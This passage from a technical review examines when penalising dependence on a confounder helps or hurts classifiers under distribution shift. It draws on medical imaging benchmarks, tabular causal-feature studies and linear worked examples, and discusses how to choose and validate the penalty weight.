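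But MINE penalises the same dependence and reached 85 without rebalancing, so the conflict cannot be the whole explanation. Batch size may also matter, because a batch of 50 X-rays contained only two or three images that went against the association, and MINE's estimator, unlike distance correlation, learned from many batches. Still, distance correlation also scored lower than MINE on the digits, where batches had 900 images.

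The low scores for MMD are weak evidence about MMD between confounder groups, because the version tested does not measure dependence between the halves. It can be large even when the halves are independent, if their averages differ.

On the original X-ray test set, rebalancing, MINE, and distance correlation with rebalancing also raised the AUROC from 79 to 88. That test set is not strictly in-distribution, so the gain does not show that removing a confounder improves accuracy on familiar data. The original retinal test set had no filtered images, and every method scored 98 or 99 on it.

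### What the penalty adds to rebalancing

Rebalancing alone produced most of the gain. On the inverted test sets, it raised the AUROC from 88 to 97 for digits, from 46 to 84 for X-rays and from 74 to 90 for retinal scans. Adding distance correlation raised these scores by another 1, 1 and 8 points. The difference on the X-rays is negligible, given standard deviations of 4 to 5 points between runs. The gain on the retinal scans is larger, but the scores from rebalancing alone had a standard deviation of 9 points there.

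Adding a penalty to rebalancing could also lower accuracy. On the inverted X-rays, the adversary with rebalancing scored 72, 12 points below rebalancing alone. For the digits and X-rays, accuracy therefore gives little reason to add a penalty. However, rebalancing left more information about the confounder in the representation, which matters if another model will reuse that representation.

Rebalancing is limited by how many images break the association. If 95% of images follow it, each exception has to appear about 19 times as often as before, so the model trains on the same few images repeatedly. If there are no exceptions, rebalancing is impossible. Exceptions are even rarer when there are several confounders. Ten binary confounders and a binary label have 2,048 combinations, many of which may not occur in the data.

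### Gains grow with the strength of confounding

Müller and Berens also varied how often the label was positive when the confounder was present, from 70% to 98% of training cases, and tested on the inverted sets.

On the digits, no method was much better than unpenalised training up to 85%. At 95%, most methods gained about 5 to 10 points. At 98%, MINE, rebalancing, and distance correlation with rebalancing gained 25 to 30 points, while distance correlation alone gained about 10. On the retinal scans, gains appeared at 90% to 93% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%, but the adversary did worse above 90% unless the data were also rebalanced.

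The linear example has the same pattern. If the correlation in the new data is −0.9, the error with the conditional penalty is 0.5 whatever the correlation was in training. Without a penalty, the error is 0.67 after training at a correlation of 0.3, 1.06 at 0.6 and 2.45 at 0.9. The stronger the correlation in training, the more weight the unpenalised model gives to the confounder, and the larger its error when the correlation reverses.

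A 95% association is extreme but plausible. Müller and Berens mention a widely used collection of COVID-19 chest X-rays in which almost all positive cases came from a single source. They also warn that a model prevented from using one confounder may switch to another. Their benchmark could not detect this because it tested only one confounder at a time.

### Pretrained models in new hospitals

Many medical classifiers now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a broad collection of images. Researchers often freeze this network and train only a small classifier on its features. Any information the features contain about the confounder is then present before the classifier is trained.

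Removing hospital-specific information from the features has often brought little benefit in hospitals absent from the training data. In *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026) classified 5,036 stomach tissue slides from five Korean hospitals as malignant or normal. They tested on each hospital in turn after training on the other four. Subtracting each hospital's average feature vector raised the AUROC of their main model from 0.820 to 0.827, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two simpler models gained up to 0.009, and a third lost 0.002.

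These data contained little confounding to remove. The slide counts that Vanchhay and colleagues give imply that the hospital explains only about 2% of the variance in the label, so a model had little to gain in training from recognising the hospital. The subtraction mainly corrects for features that are shifted in a new hospital. This requires some unlabelled slides from that hospital, but ten were enough. Without any, the AUROC was only 0.002 lower.

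Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, removed information about scanning site from the frozen features of a brain-scan model by repeatedly training a linear site classifier and deleting the directions it used. A probe's score for predicting the site, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.94 to 0.07. Balanced accuracy at predicting sex in unseen sites rose from 58.0% to 62.6%, but the gain was not significant. Rahbar attributes the weak results to the features, which contained little information about sex or diagnosis to begin with.

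*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) suggests that removal may not help for another reason, which is that the scanner information in a model's features does not determine how much a classifier's performance drops when the scanner changes. A linear classifier could identify the scanner from the blood-cell features of 11 pretrained models with at least 99% accuracy. The rank correlation between this accuracy and the models' performance losses on other datasets was −0.09. But all 11 accuracies were so close to 100% that a relationship would have been very hard to detect.

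In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) took slides from two real hospitals for each of four cancer datasets. They controlled the confounding by varying the association between hospital and diagnosis in the training slides from none to complete. The test slides had no association. Accuracy fell as the training association grew, for most of six pretrained models and for two ways of combining a slide's features.

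They then applied ComBat, a standard correction that removes each hospital's shift and scale from the features. Balanced accuracy, averaged over all strengths of association, fell in 34 of 48 comparisons and rose in 14, with an average change of −0.63 points. The effect ranged from a gain of 7.8 points on one breast cancer dataset to a loss of 8.5 on another. Averaging over all strengths includes training sets with little or no confounding, where the correction cannot help, so it may hide some benefit when confounding is strong.

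Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* that correcting the features of pathology models after pretraining reduced the risk of errors due to hospital differences, but did not eliminate it.

### Penalties during fine-tuning

Larger gains came from a penalty that changed the pretrained network itself. Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, fine-tuned two pathology models, UNI and CONCH, to distinguish subtypes of lung cancer and of kidney cancer. They penalized the MMD between hospitals within each subtype, with lambda set to 1.5 throughout.

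In one setting, the penalty compared four training hospitals with one another, and the test hospital was not among them. In another, it compared a training hospital with unlabelled images from the test hospital, using the classifier's own predictions as labels. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a classifier trained on the original features.

| Setting | UNI, lung | UNI, kidney | CONCH, lung | CONCH, kidney |
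|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hospital, no images from it in training | +2.2 | not tested | +2.0 | not tested |
| Unlabelled images from the test hospital | +6.0 | +3.2 | +8.1 | +10.8 |
| The same, tested on other images from that hospital | +5.3 | +2.8 | +5.6 | +9.8 |
| The same, with a 70/30 mix of subtypes in that hospital | +1.7 | +1.9 | +2.5 | +6.2 |
| Whole slides instead of small patches | +12.0 | +2.1 | +4.3 | −0.9 |

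In the main experiments, every hospital contributed equal numbers of both subtypes, so hospital and label were unrelated and rebalancing could not have produced the accuracy gains. The penalty helped by making images from different hospitals look alike to the classifier, not by removing a shortcut. The gains shrank when the test hospital had a different mix of subtypes, a change in P(Y) that Theorem 4.2 excludes. The slide results are less reliable than the patch results because each hospital had only 12 to 43 slides.

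The penalty raised accuracy even without fine-tuning. With UNI on lung cancer, when unlabelled images from the test hospital were available, applying the penalty to a small network added on top of frozen features raised accuracy from 78.8% to 83.9%, compared with 84.9% for fine-tuning. For a new hospital, accuracy was 81.6% without the penalty, 82.5% with frozen features and 83.8% with fine-tuning.

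The training environments can also be too similar for a penalty to have much effect. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) predicted a numerical label from images using frozen features from CLIP, a general-purpose image model. It compared unpenalised training with IRM and with group DRO, which minimises the loss in the worst environment. All three produced nearly the same model and had large errors on shifted data. The paper attributes this to similar environments and rich pretrained features. With such features, a single classifier can fit every training environment well, so an invariance penalty has little to correct.

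A penalty that protects against one kind of shift may not protect against others. In *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, Hua and Zhou (2026) recoloured tissue images to simulate five laboratories with different stains. Their training objective combined random changes in style, agreement between two stainings of the same image, and a penalty on differences between laboratories within each class. On frozen features from a pathology model, this objective raised the AUROC in unseen simulated laboratories from 92.3% to 93.4%. But on 150 patients from other institutions, all the methods they tested, with or without a penalty, performed at chance level. Hua and Zhou attribute the failure mainly to the images' scale, which did not vary across the simulated laboratories.

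## When does removing the confounder lower accuracy on shifted data?

Removing a confounder lowers accuracy on shifted data when the confounder still helps predict the label there. For example, a new hospital may have sicker patients, but severity may affect recovery in the same way as before. A model that ignores severity then loses useful information without becoming more robust to the shift. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is common in tabular data such as surveys and hospital records, where the variable that differs between environments is often one that nobody recorded.

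### When the pooled data show the wrong sign

Reddy and colleagues simulated data in which a hidden variable U influences both the input X and the label Y, and the average of U differs widely between environments. Within each environment, Y rises with X. But a linear regression on the pooled data predicts that Y falls as X rises, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. They saw similar behaviour from IRM, group DRO and V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between environments.

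A small example shows how this happens. Let X be the dose of a drug, Y the patient's recovery and U the severity of the illness, all measured relative to an average. Sicker patients get higher doses and recover less well:

X = U + noise₁

Y = X − 2U + noise₂

Both noise terms have variance 1. The three training hospitals are equal in size, with U values of −3, 0 and 3. Within each hospital, one more unit of the drug improves recovery by one unit. In the pooled data, X has variance 7 and covariance −5 with Y, so the regression slope is −0.71 and the drug appears harmful.

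The model can learn the correct slope if it also receives m, the average dose in the patient's hospital, which reveals U. Its best prediction is then X − 2m. Reddy and colleagues similarly give their model the mean, standard deviation and quantiles of X in each environment. In a new hospital, computing m requires the doses of a group of patients, but not their outcomes.

A strong penalty on dependence between the prediction and the hospital rules this out. A linear model that receives only the dose then has to predict the same recovery for everyone. If it also receives m, its best prediction is X − m, which has the correct slope but doesn't account for recovery being worse in some hospitals. The table shows the mean squared errors in the training hospitals and in two new ones.

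| Prediction | Training hospitals | New hospital with sicker patients (U = 6) | New hospital with average patients (U = 0) and doses 6 units higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, dose only: −0.71X | 4.4 | 6.9 | 109.7 |
| Penalty, dose only: 0 | 8 | 38 | 38 |
| Penalty, dose and hospital average: X − m | 7 | 37 | 37 |
| No penalty, dose and hospital average: X − 2m | 1 | 1 | 145 |

If the new hospital has sicker patients, the model that uses the hospital average is as accurate as before, but both penalised models do much worse. If the new hospital simply prescribes more, a high average dose no longer indicates severe illness, and the model that uses the average has the largest error of the four.

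Under Veitch and colleagues' rule, the marginal penalty is the right one here because the dose affects recovery and severity affects both dose and recovery. But their guarantee assumes that the label (recovery) has the same distribution in the new data, and in this example average recovery changes with severity.

Reddy and colleagues also gave the model another variable that U influences, which improved its predictions further. A model that received U itself did best.

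### Splitting up the predictive information

To explain such results, Reddy and colleagues split up I(Y; Ŷ), the information that a prediction Ŷ has about the label. With E for the environment, their formula can be written as

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(H; Y | E) + ½[I(H; E) − I(H; E | Y)] + ½[I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | H)] − I(H; Y | Ŷ)

The terms have these meanings:

- I(H; Y | E) is the information that the representation has about the label within environments.
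- I(H; E) measures how much the representation differs between environments, and I(H; E | Y) measures this among cases with the same label.
- I(Y; E) measures how much the frequency of the labels differs between environments, and I(Y; E | H) measures how much the relation between representation and label differs.
- I(H; Y | Ŷ) is information about the label that the representation contains but the prediction does not use.

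The formula follows from the chain rule for information, which gives

I(H; Y) + I(H; E | Y) = I(H; E) + I(H; Y | E)

Swapping H and Y in this equation gives a second version. The formula is the average of the two versions minus what is not used in the prediction, and it requires only that the prediction be computed from H.

When the environment is the confounder, a marginal penalty reduces I(H; E), which has a plus sign, so it can reduce the information in the prediction. A conditional penalty does not directly have this problem, because it reduces I(H; E | Y), which has a minus sign. But changing one term usually changes others.

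Reddy and colleagues claim that both brackets are zero if U influences both the input and the label, and one of these causes the other. Only the information within environments and the unused information would then matter. They conclude that a model should learn how the input and label are related in each environment, rather than one relation that holds in all of them.

But the causal graph does not guarantee this. The two brackets are equal because each contains the difference I(H; Y) − I(H; Y | E). According to the proof, the graph implies that one difference is at most zero and the other at least zero, which can only be true if both are zero. In the drug example, suppose there are many hospitals and U has a Gaussian distribution with variance 6. The dose then has 0.30 nats of information about recovery in the pooled data and 0.35 within hospitals. If U improved recovery instead, so that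 Y = X + 2U + noise₂, the figures would be 1.27 and 0.35.

On real datasets, Reddy and colleagues often estimated the brackets to be close to zero, so their conclusion may be approximately right there. Information also differs from accuracy. They point out that a classifier that gets every case wrong has as much information about a binary label as one that gets every case right.

### Sixteen tabular datasets

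The question arose from *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024), which tested whether models that use only causes of the label transfer better to new environments. The experiment covered 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, Nastl and Hardt used published research to sort the features by their causal relation to the label. In predicting diabetes, for example, they classed education and past smoking as causal, and obesity and diet as "arguably causal" because a diagnosis can also change how people live. They classed high blood pressure as anti-causal, meaning that diabetes contributes to it.

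Models using all the features had the highest accuracy in both familiar and new environments in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, accuracy also fell less from familiar to new environments with all the features than with causal features alone. It fell less with causal features only when predicting hospital deaths, where the causal model predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones raised accuracy in new environments in all five tasks where this was possible.

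The causal models used only 4 of 23 features to predict income and 5 of 7,491 to predict hospital deaths. In seven of the 16 tasks, they did little more than predict the most common label. The comparison therefore shows that discarding most of the features lowers accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of removing a single confounder.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for the result. In three of the datasets, many features that Nastl and Hardt had called causal were among those whose relation to the label changed most between environments. For income, these included birthplace and race. Many of the other features had a stable relation to the label. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either Nastl and Hardt misclassified features or hidden confounders influenced the supposedly causal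 relations.

They also simulated a case where causal features do win:

y = a·x + s × (b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a set of non-causal features, and s multiplies the effect of r and equals 1 in training. The model with all features predicted better when s stayed at 1 in the test data, and the model with only x predicted better when s became −1. If x and r are unrelated and b·r has variance v, the errors are 1 + (1 − s)²v with all features and 1 + s²v with only x. Including the non-causal features therefore lowers the error when s is above 1/2, that is, when they keep more than half their original effect.

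This resembles the result for anchor regression, where predicting with the true effect helped only for large shifts. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) argues that a benchmark can test causal methods only if the spurious correlation reverses or becomes much less informative in the test data. The inverted X-ray set of Müller and Berens meets this condition. The tabular datasets probably do not, since many of their non-causal features are stable.

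### Boosted trees and invariance methods

Reddy and colleagues compared five methods on up to eight of these tabular datasets. They used Nastl and Hardt's feature groups, each of which includes all the smaller ones. They trained the plain network and boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, without any penalty. The table shows average accuracy in new environments.

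| Method | Causal features | Causal and arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Plain network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Almost all of the improvement for boosted trees came from the arguably causal features. The remaining features added only 0.3 points, and they slightly lowered the accuracy of the plain network, group DRO and V-REx. These results are good evidence against using only features that are certainly causal, but they only weakly support adding features that are clearly not causal.

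The averages also cover five random choices of settings such as learning rate and penalty weight, so they include runs with poor settings. With all features, IRM and V-REx reached only 71.2% and 59.7% in familiar environments, compared with 85.2% for boosted trees, so a large part of their low accuracy is not due to the shift.

An appendix gives results for three of the methods after tuning. Reddy and colleagues tried 100 settings per method on each of five datasets and chose the best by accuracy in familiar environments. The table shows accuracy in new environments.

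| Dataset | Plain network | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 61.8% | 57.6% | 50.9% |
| Food stamps | 82.0% | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| Diabetes | 83.2% | 82.9% | 43.5% |
| Income | 81.5% | 80.2% | 60.2% |
| Unemployment | 96.0% | 96.1% | 94.8% |
| Average | 80.9% | 79.6% | 65.5% |

After tuning, the plain network was 1.3 points more accurate than group DRO on average, and most of that difference came from hospital readmission. IRM still did much worse, but its training seems to have failed on some datasets. On diabetes, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 32 points between runs. On food stamps, income and unemployment, its accuracy was the same in every run, which suggests it gave everyone the same label. This is evidence that IRM is hard to train, rather than that an invariant representation would be inaccurate.

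Neither study tested a penalty on dependence between the representation and a measured confounder. IRM, V-REx and group DRO are designed to predict well in every environment, and feature selection removes whole columns of the data. Nastl and Hardt did train models with an adversary and with an MMD penalty to make representations similar across environments. But they grouped both with the standard methods, so their main comparison does not isolate the effect of these penalties.

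Researchers disagree about why boosted trees do so well. In *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026), from the same group as Reddy and colleagues, argue that boosting implicitly divides the data into environments and learns to predict well within them. According to *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (2026), boosting can also fit patterns caused by a hidden confounder, and then loses accuracy when the confounding changes. The paper's method slows the trees' learning in the directions along which many features vary together, since a hidden confounder that affects many features should appear there. Both papers can be right, because the drug example shows that the same use of environment information can help under one shift and do great harm under another.

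### Removing a feature that adds no information

Removal can lower accuracy even when the spurious feature adds no information beyond the other features. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show this for linear models with more features than training cases. Many models then fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent tends to find the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which depends on whether the spurious feature is included.

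In their simplest example, the label is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training case has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2, so it contains no information about the effect of z₂.

- Without s, the smallest weights that fit are 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂. The model predicts 2z₁.
- With s, the model can put a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s. The sum of squared weights falls from 4 to 2, and the prediction is z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂.

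The true weight on z₂ is 2, so the model that uses s is better whenever α is between 0 and 4. When α is 2, that model predicts every new case perfectly, although the training case gave no information about the effect of z₂. When α is negative or above 4, removing s improves the predictions.

The general argument is similar. Let u be the part of the true weights that the training data do not reveal, and let v be the same part of the weights that determine s. Without s, the model's weights are wrong by u. With s, they are wrong by u − wv, where w is the weight on s. If Σ is the matrix of average products of the features in the test data, the squared errors are uᵀΣu and (u − wv)ᵀΣ(u − wv). Removing s therefore increases the error exactly when

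w² vᵀΣv < 2w uᵀΣv

Because Σ describes the test data, removing the same confounder can help one group of people and hurt another. Suppose the label is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, with the same kind of training case. The model with s learns the correct weight of 2 on z₂ but a weight of −2 on z₃. Removing s therefore makes predictions worse for people who differ mainly in z₂ and better for those who differ mainly in z₃.

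Khani and Liang also prove that removing s can increase the error even when both the training and test data are rebalanced so that s and y are independent. This can happen because the effect of removing s also depends on how the other features are distributed.

These examples remove s only as an input, so the model may still use anything correlated with it. A penalty that forces the prediction to be uncorrelated with s would usually lower accuracy more. In the first example with α = 2, if z₁ and z₂ are independent with variance 1, the squared correlation r² between s and y is 0.9, so a prediction uncorrelated with s could explain at most 1 − r² = 10% of the variance of y.

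### Who gains and who loses

In one experiment, Khani and Liang trained a small network on 1,000 celebrity photographs to recognise whether the person wore lipstick. The spurious feature was whether the person wore earrings, and they trained the network both with and without it as an extra input.

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the earrings input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
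| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All photographs | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the confounder lowered average accuracy by one point but raised accuracy in the smallest group by 26 points. If the four groups were equally common in new data, removal would raise average accuracy from 73.3% to 77.6%. The experiment is therefore evidence for removal when the link between lipstick and earrings weakens, and against it when the new data contain more people who wear both or neither.

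Removing one spurious feature can also make a model depend more on another, as Müller and Berens feared for their benchmark. In a linear example with two such features, removing one increased the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1. In the photographs, Khani and Liang compared a network given both hair colour and earrings with one given only earrings. They counted a prediction as robust only if it was correct for both values of the earrings input. Without hair colour, robust accuracy fell from 68.5% to 66.7%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 83.9% to 83.5%.

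The proposed remedy is self-training. A model that uses the spurious feature labels a large set of unlabelled cases, and a second model learns from these labels without access to that feature. On the photographs, this raised accuracy from 82.5% to 83.2% and kept accuracy in the earrings-only group at 58.7%. In the linear theory, the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first, including its errors. The network did not make the same errors, and the theory does not explain why.

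More labelled data also help. In an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, where the second digit was a spurious clue to the first, the difference between models with and without the clue shrank as the training set grew from 500 to 50,000 pairs. The problem therefore occurs mostly with small datasets, whereas no amount of data from the same hospitals would remove the loss in the drug example.

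### Which shifts leave room for a gain

Without a shift, removing the confounder can improve average accuracy only by making up for limited data or imperfect training. Any prediction made from H can also be made from X, so the best predictor based on H cannot beat the best one based on X. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove fundamental limits on removal methods when the test data come from the training distribution. They also test such methods under distribution shift on several kinds of medical data. They argue that researchers should work out in detail how a dataset became biased, because the methods rely on assumptions about this that usually go unstated.

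Whether removing the confounder lowers accuracy on shifted data depends on which relations stay the same. If only the distribution of C changes and P(Y | X, C) stays the same, a model that uses C correctly is still the best possible. The new hospital with sicker patients is an example.

In the chest X-rays of Müller and Berens, by contrast, P(Y | X, C) changes between training and test. For a man whose X-ray is equally typical of patients with and without an effusion, the probability of an effusion is about 95% in the training data and 50% in the balanced test set. A model that learned to use sex correctly in training is therefore wrong on the test set, and removing the information about sex can help.

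In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) prove that ordinary training performs about as well as invariant prediction under certain conditions on the data. They also find that models come closer to the best possible ones as the shifts within the training data grow.

### Using the confounder instead of erasing it

If P(Y | X, C) is stable, a model can infer the confounder and adjust to its new distribution. Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, do this with a mixture of experts, a model made of several predictors and a rule for weighting them. They call the hidden confounder Z and assume that it has a limited number of values. The prediction is

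P(Y | X) = sum over z of P(z | X) × P(Y | X, z)

with one expert for each value z. Nobody has to measure Z, but the training data must contain a proxy S, another variable that depends on Z. In one of their examples, X is taking part in a social programme, Y is a child's cognitive ability and Z is the family's socioeconomic status. The father's occupation and the family's income serve as the proxy. The method works as follows:

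1. Train an encoder to estimate P(Z | X) and a decoder to estimate P(S | Z), so that together they predict the proxy from the input.
2. Train the experts on the labels, weighting each one by P(z | X).
3. In the new data, estimate how common each value of Z is from the unlabelled inputs.
4. Multiply each weight P(z | X) by the new frequency of z divided by its old frequency, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.

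Suppose Z has two equally common values in training, and a certain input is equally likely under both. The expert for the first value gives the label a probability of 0.9 and the expert for the second gives it 0.2, so the combined prediction is 0.55. If 80% of new cases have the first value, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and the prediction rises to 0.76. A penalty that removed Z from the representation would prevent this adjustment.

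The proxy is not needed for new cases. Data from several sources, such as health centres with different mixes of patients, can also replace the proxy, and only one source needs labels.

The method relies on these assumptions:

- The proxy is independent of the input once Z is known. Family income must not affect who joins the programme except through socioeconomic status.
- The proxy has at least as many values as Z, and its distributions at the different values of Z are linearly independent.
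- Every value of Z in the new data also occurred in training.
- For each value of Z, some inputs point to it with a probability of at least η, where η is more than one half.
- The joint distribution of input and label at each value of Z does not change.

Prashant and colleagues prove that if two models fit the inputs and proxies equally well, their values of P(Z | X) differ by at most a constant times (1 − η)/(2η − 1), apart from how they label the values of Z. This ratio is about 0.01 when η is 0.99, 0.125 when η is 0.9, and 2 when η is 0.6. At 0.6 the bound is almost uninformative, since probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. They also show that η approaches 1 as the number of informative features grows, so the assumption is more plausible for images than for short questionnaires.

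They report better results than existing methods on artificial and real data. Reddy and colleagues think their own formula supports such models, but note that the assumptions exclude cases like their simulation, where U is continuous and a new environment can lie far outside the training range.

The X-ray experiment also violates the assumption of a fixed joint distribution. If Z were the patient's sex, the expert for men would learn that about 95% of them have an effusion. Reweighting would correct for a change in the proportion of men, but the expert would still assign a 95% probability of effusion to an ambiguous X-ray of a man in a hospital where only 50% of men had one.

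## How is the penalty's strength chosen and its effect checked?

Engineers usually choose a network's settings by holding back part of the training data and keeping the settings that give the best predictions on it. This fails for the penalty weight lambda because the held-back data contain the same confounding. In the earlier linear example, where the label and confounder had a correlation of 0.6 in training, the squared error on the held-back data is 0.390 without a penalty and 0.500 with a strong conditional penalty, so engineers using this method would set lambda to zero.

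*A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) explains that validation can still identify the best model when new data is much harder to predict, as long as the same model stays the best one. If the shift in data changes which model is best, validation favours the wrong model however precise it is, so more validation data would not help.

Two recent studies seem more favourable to ordinary validation. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports six searches over learning rates and similar settings. In five, the setting that did best on familiar images was not the best on at least one shifted test set. But several of the differences were within the noise, and the setting chosen for polyp images was also the best on average over three shifted sets. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), selecting models on familiar data usually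 gave better models than selecting them on data with an unseen combination of attributes, although the average gap to the best possible choice was still 9.26%. Neither study tuned a penalty against a confounder. A better learning rate tends to help on all data, whereas a larger lambda is meant to raise accuracy on shifted data and usually lowers it on familiar data.

Data from the target population would solve the problem but are usually unavailable during training. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising activities from motion sensors, warns that selecting on the test data makes the reported results too optimistic.

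### What a sweep of lambda looks like

In the linear example, the best lambda depends on the data used to choose it. The table uses a marginal penalty, lambda times the squared covariance between the representation H and the confounder C. r is the correlation between C and the label in the validation data.

| Lambda | Covariance of H and C | Weight on C | Error at r = 0.6 | Error at r = 0 | Error at r = −0.6 |
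|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.390 | 0.658 | 0.926 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.430 | 0.552 | 0.673 |
| 1.56 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.524 |
| 5 | 0.10 | −0.13 | 0.640 | 0.542 | 0.444 |
| 100 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0.743 | 0.576 | 0.409 |

The best lambda is 0 when the validation data resemble the training data, 1.56 when they are balanced, and the largest value tried when their correlation is reversed. The covariance keeps falling after the model has stopped using C, so a lower penalty value does not always mean a better model.

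A sweep can also end in a nearly constant prediction. Suppose the model receives only x1, the noisy measurement of the label, so it cannot subtract C. Its weight on x1 is then 1/(2 + 0.36 × lambda), which is 0.5 without a penalty, 0.18 at a lambda of 10 and 0.03 at 100. At 100, the penalty is close to zero only because the model predicts nearly the same value for everyone.

Lambda has no natural scale, because its useful range depends on the measure, the kernel width and the size of the prediction loss. Vardi and colleagues used 1.5 with an MMD penalty, while Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, tried 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million with a different MMD penalty. A sweep should start where the penalty has no visible effect and multiply lambda by three or ten each time until the predictions become constant. Steps of a factor of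 100 can miss the useful range, as a jump from 0.5 to 50 would in the table.

### Validation data without the confounding

If someone has recorded the confounder for the validation cases, reweighting can remove its association with the label. Each case gets the weight

P(Y) × P(C) / P(Y, C)

where the probabilities are those of its label, its confounder value and the combination of the two. Makar and colleagues prove that the weighted loss equals, on average, the loss in a population where label and confounder are unrelated. This requires every combination to occur in the data, and cases with the same label and confounder value to look alike in both populations.

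In Müller and Berens, 95% of the chest X-rays followed the association, so the common combinations get a weight of 0.53 and the rare ones a weight of 10. In a validation set of 1,000 images, the 50 exceptions then carry half the total weight, and the weighted loss is about as noisy as an average over 190 equally weighted images. Collecting more exceptions reduces this noise, but adding more typical images hardly helps.

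Another criterion is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any combination of label and confounder. It does not depend on how common the combinations are, so it suits cases where the future mix is unknown. But it is much noisier than the average accuracy over all four combinations. If each rare combination has 25 validation images and the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is 8 points for one rare combination and about 3 points for the average.

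*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a minority group has only two validation images. A model that guesses has a 25% chance of getting both right, so among 20 such models at least one almost certainly will. In one of the study's experiments, selecting by group accuracy on the validation data led to a model that did worse in testing than another candidate.

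*ShakyPrepend* (2026) compares the two criteria at different sample sizes. Tuning on the worst group's loss improved that loss with 26,000 training cases but was unreliable with 260, where tuning on the overall loss sometimes gave a better result even for the worst group. When the groups reflect a confounder, however, the overall loss has to be reweighted, or tuning on it will tend to select a lambda of zero again. *SpurCon* (2026), which classifies skin images, ranks settings by worst-group accuracy but also favours stable results between runs and good average accuracy.

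Both criteria need confounder labels, even for a method that trains without them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selected every final model in its comparison by worst-group accuracy, so even the results of methods that train without group labels depended on those labels.

When only the environments are known, one can choose lambda by training on all but one of them, validating on the one left out, and repeating this for each environment. This multiplies the training time and works only if future shifts resemble the differences between the existing environments. For example, if five hospitals all had the same confounding, holding out each in turn would lead to the same wrong lambda.

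*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) proposes a criterion that needs neither kind of label. A generator alters validation images to change the model's prediction, and a teacher judges whether each alteration would really change the correct answer. The criterion is the share of alterations the teacher accepts. If the model relies on a scanner artefact, many alterations will change only the artefact, and the teacher should reject them. The criterion fails if the generator cannot alter the confounder or the teacher does not recognise it.

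### Setting a limit on dependence instead

Instead of choosing lambda, one can choose how much dependence to allow and let training find the lambda that achieves it. After each batch or group of batches, lambda changes as follows:

new lambda = max(0, lambda + step × (measured dependence − limit))

Lambda rises while the dependence is above the limit and falls while it is below. In the linear example, a limit of 0.1 on the covariance between H and C would bring lambda to 5. If the size of the prediction loss changes, the limit still allows the same amount of dependence, but a fixed lambda does not.

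Makar and colleagues show that such a limit bounds how much the loss can rise when the association between label and confounder changes. Let τ be the largest MMD allowed between the two confounder groups in the population where label and confounder are unrelated. If the representation determines the label, the average loss under any other association is less than 2τ above the loss in that population. Changing the association only changes how the cases with each label are divided between the groups, so it affects the loss only to the extent that the loss differs between groups among cases with the same label. The limit on MMD caps the contribution of each of the two labels at τ.

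The bound uses MMD itself, but training usually penalises its square, so a limit of 0.0025 on the square gives τ = 0.05 and a bound of 0.10. The bound also requires the loss to belong to the class of functions over which MMD is defined, which is hard to check for a deep network.

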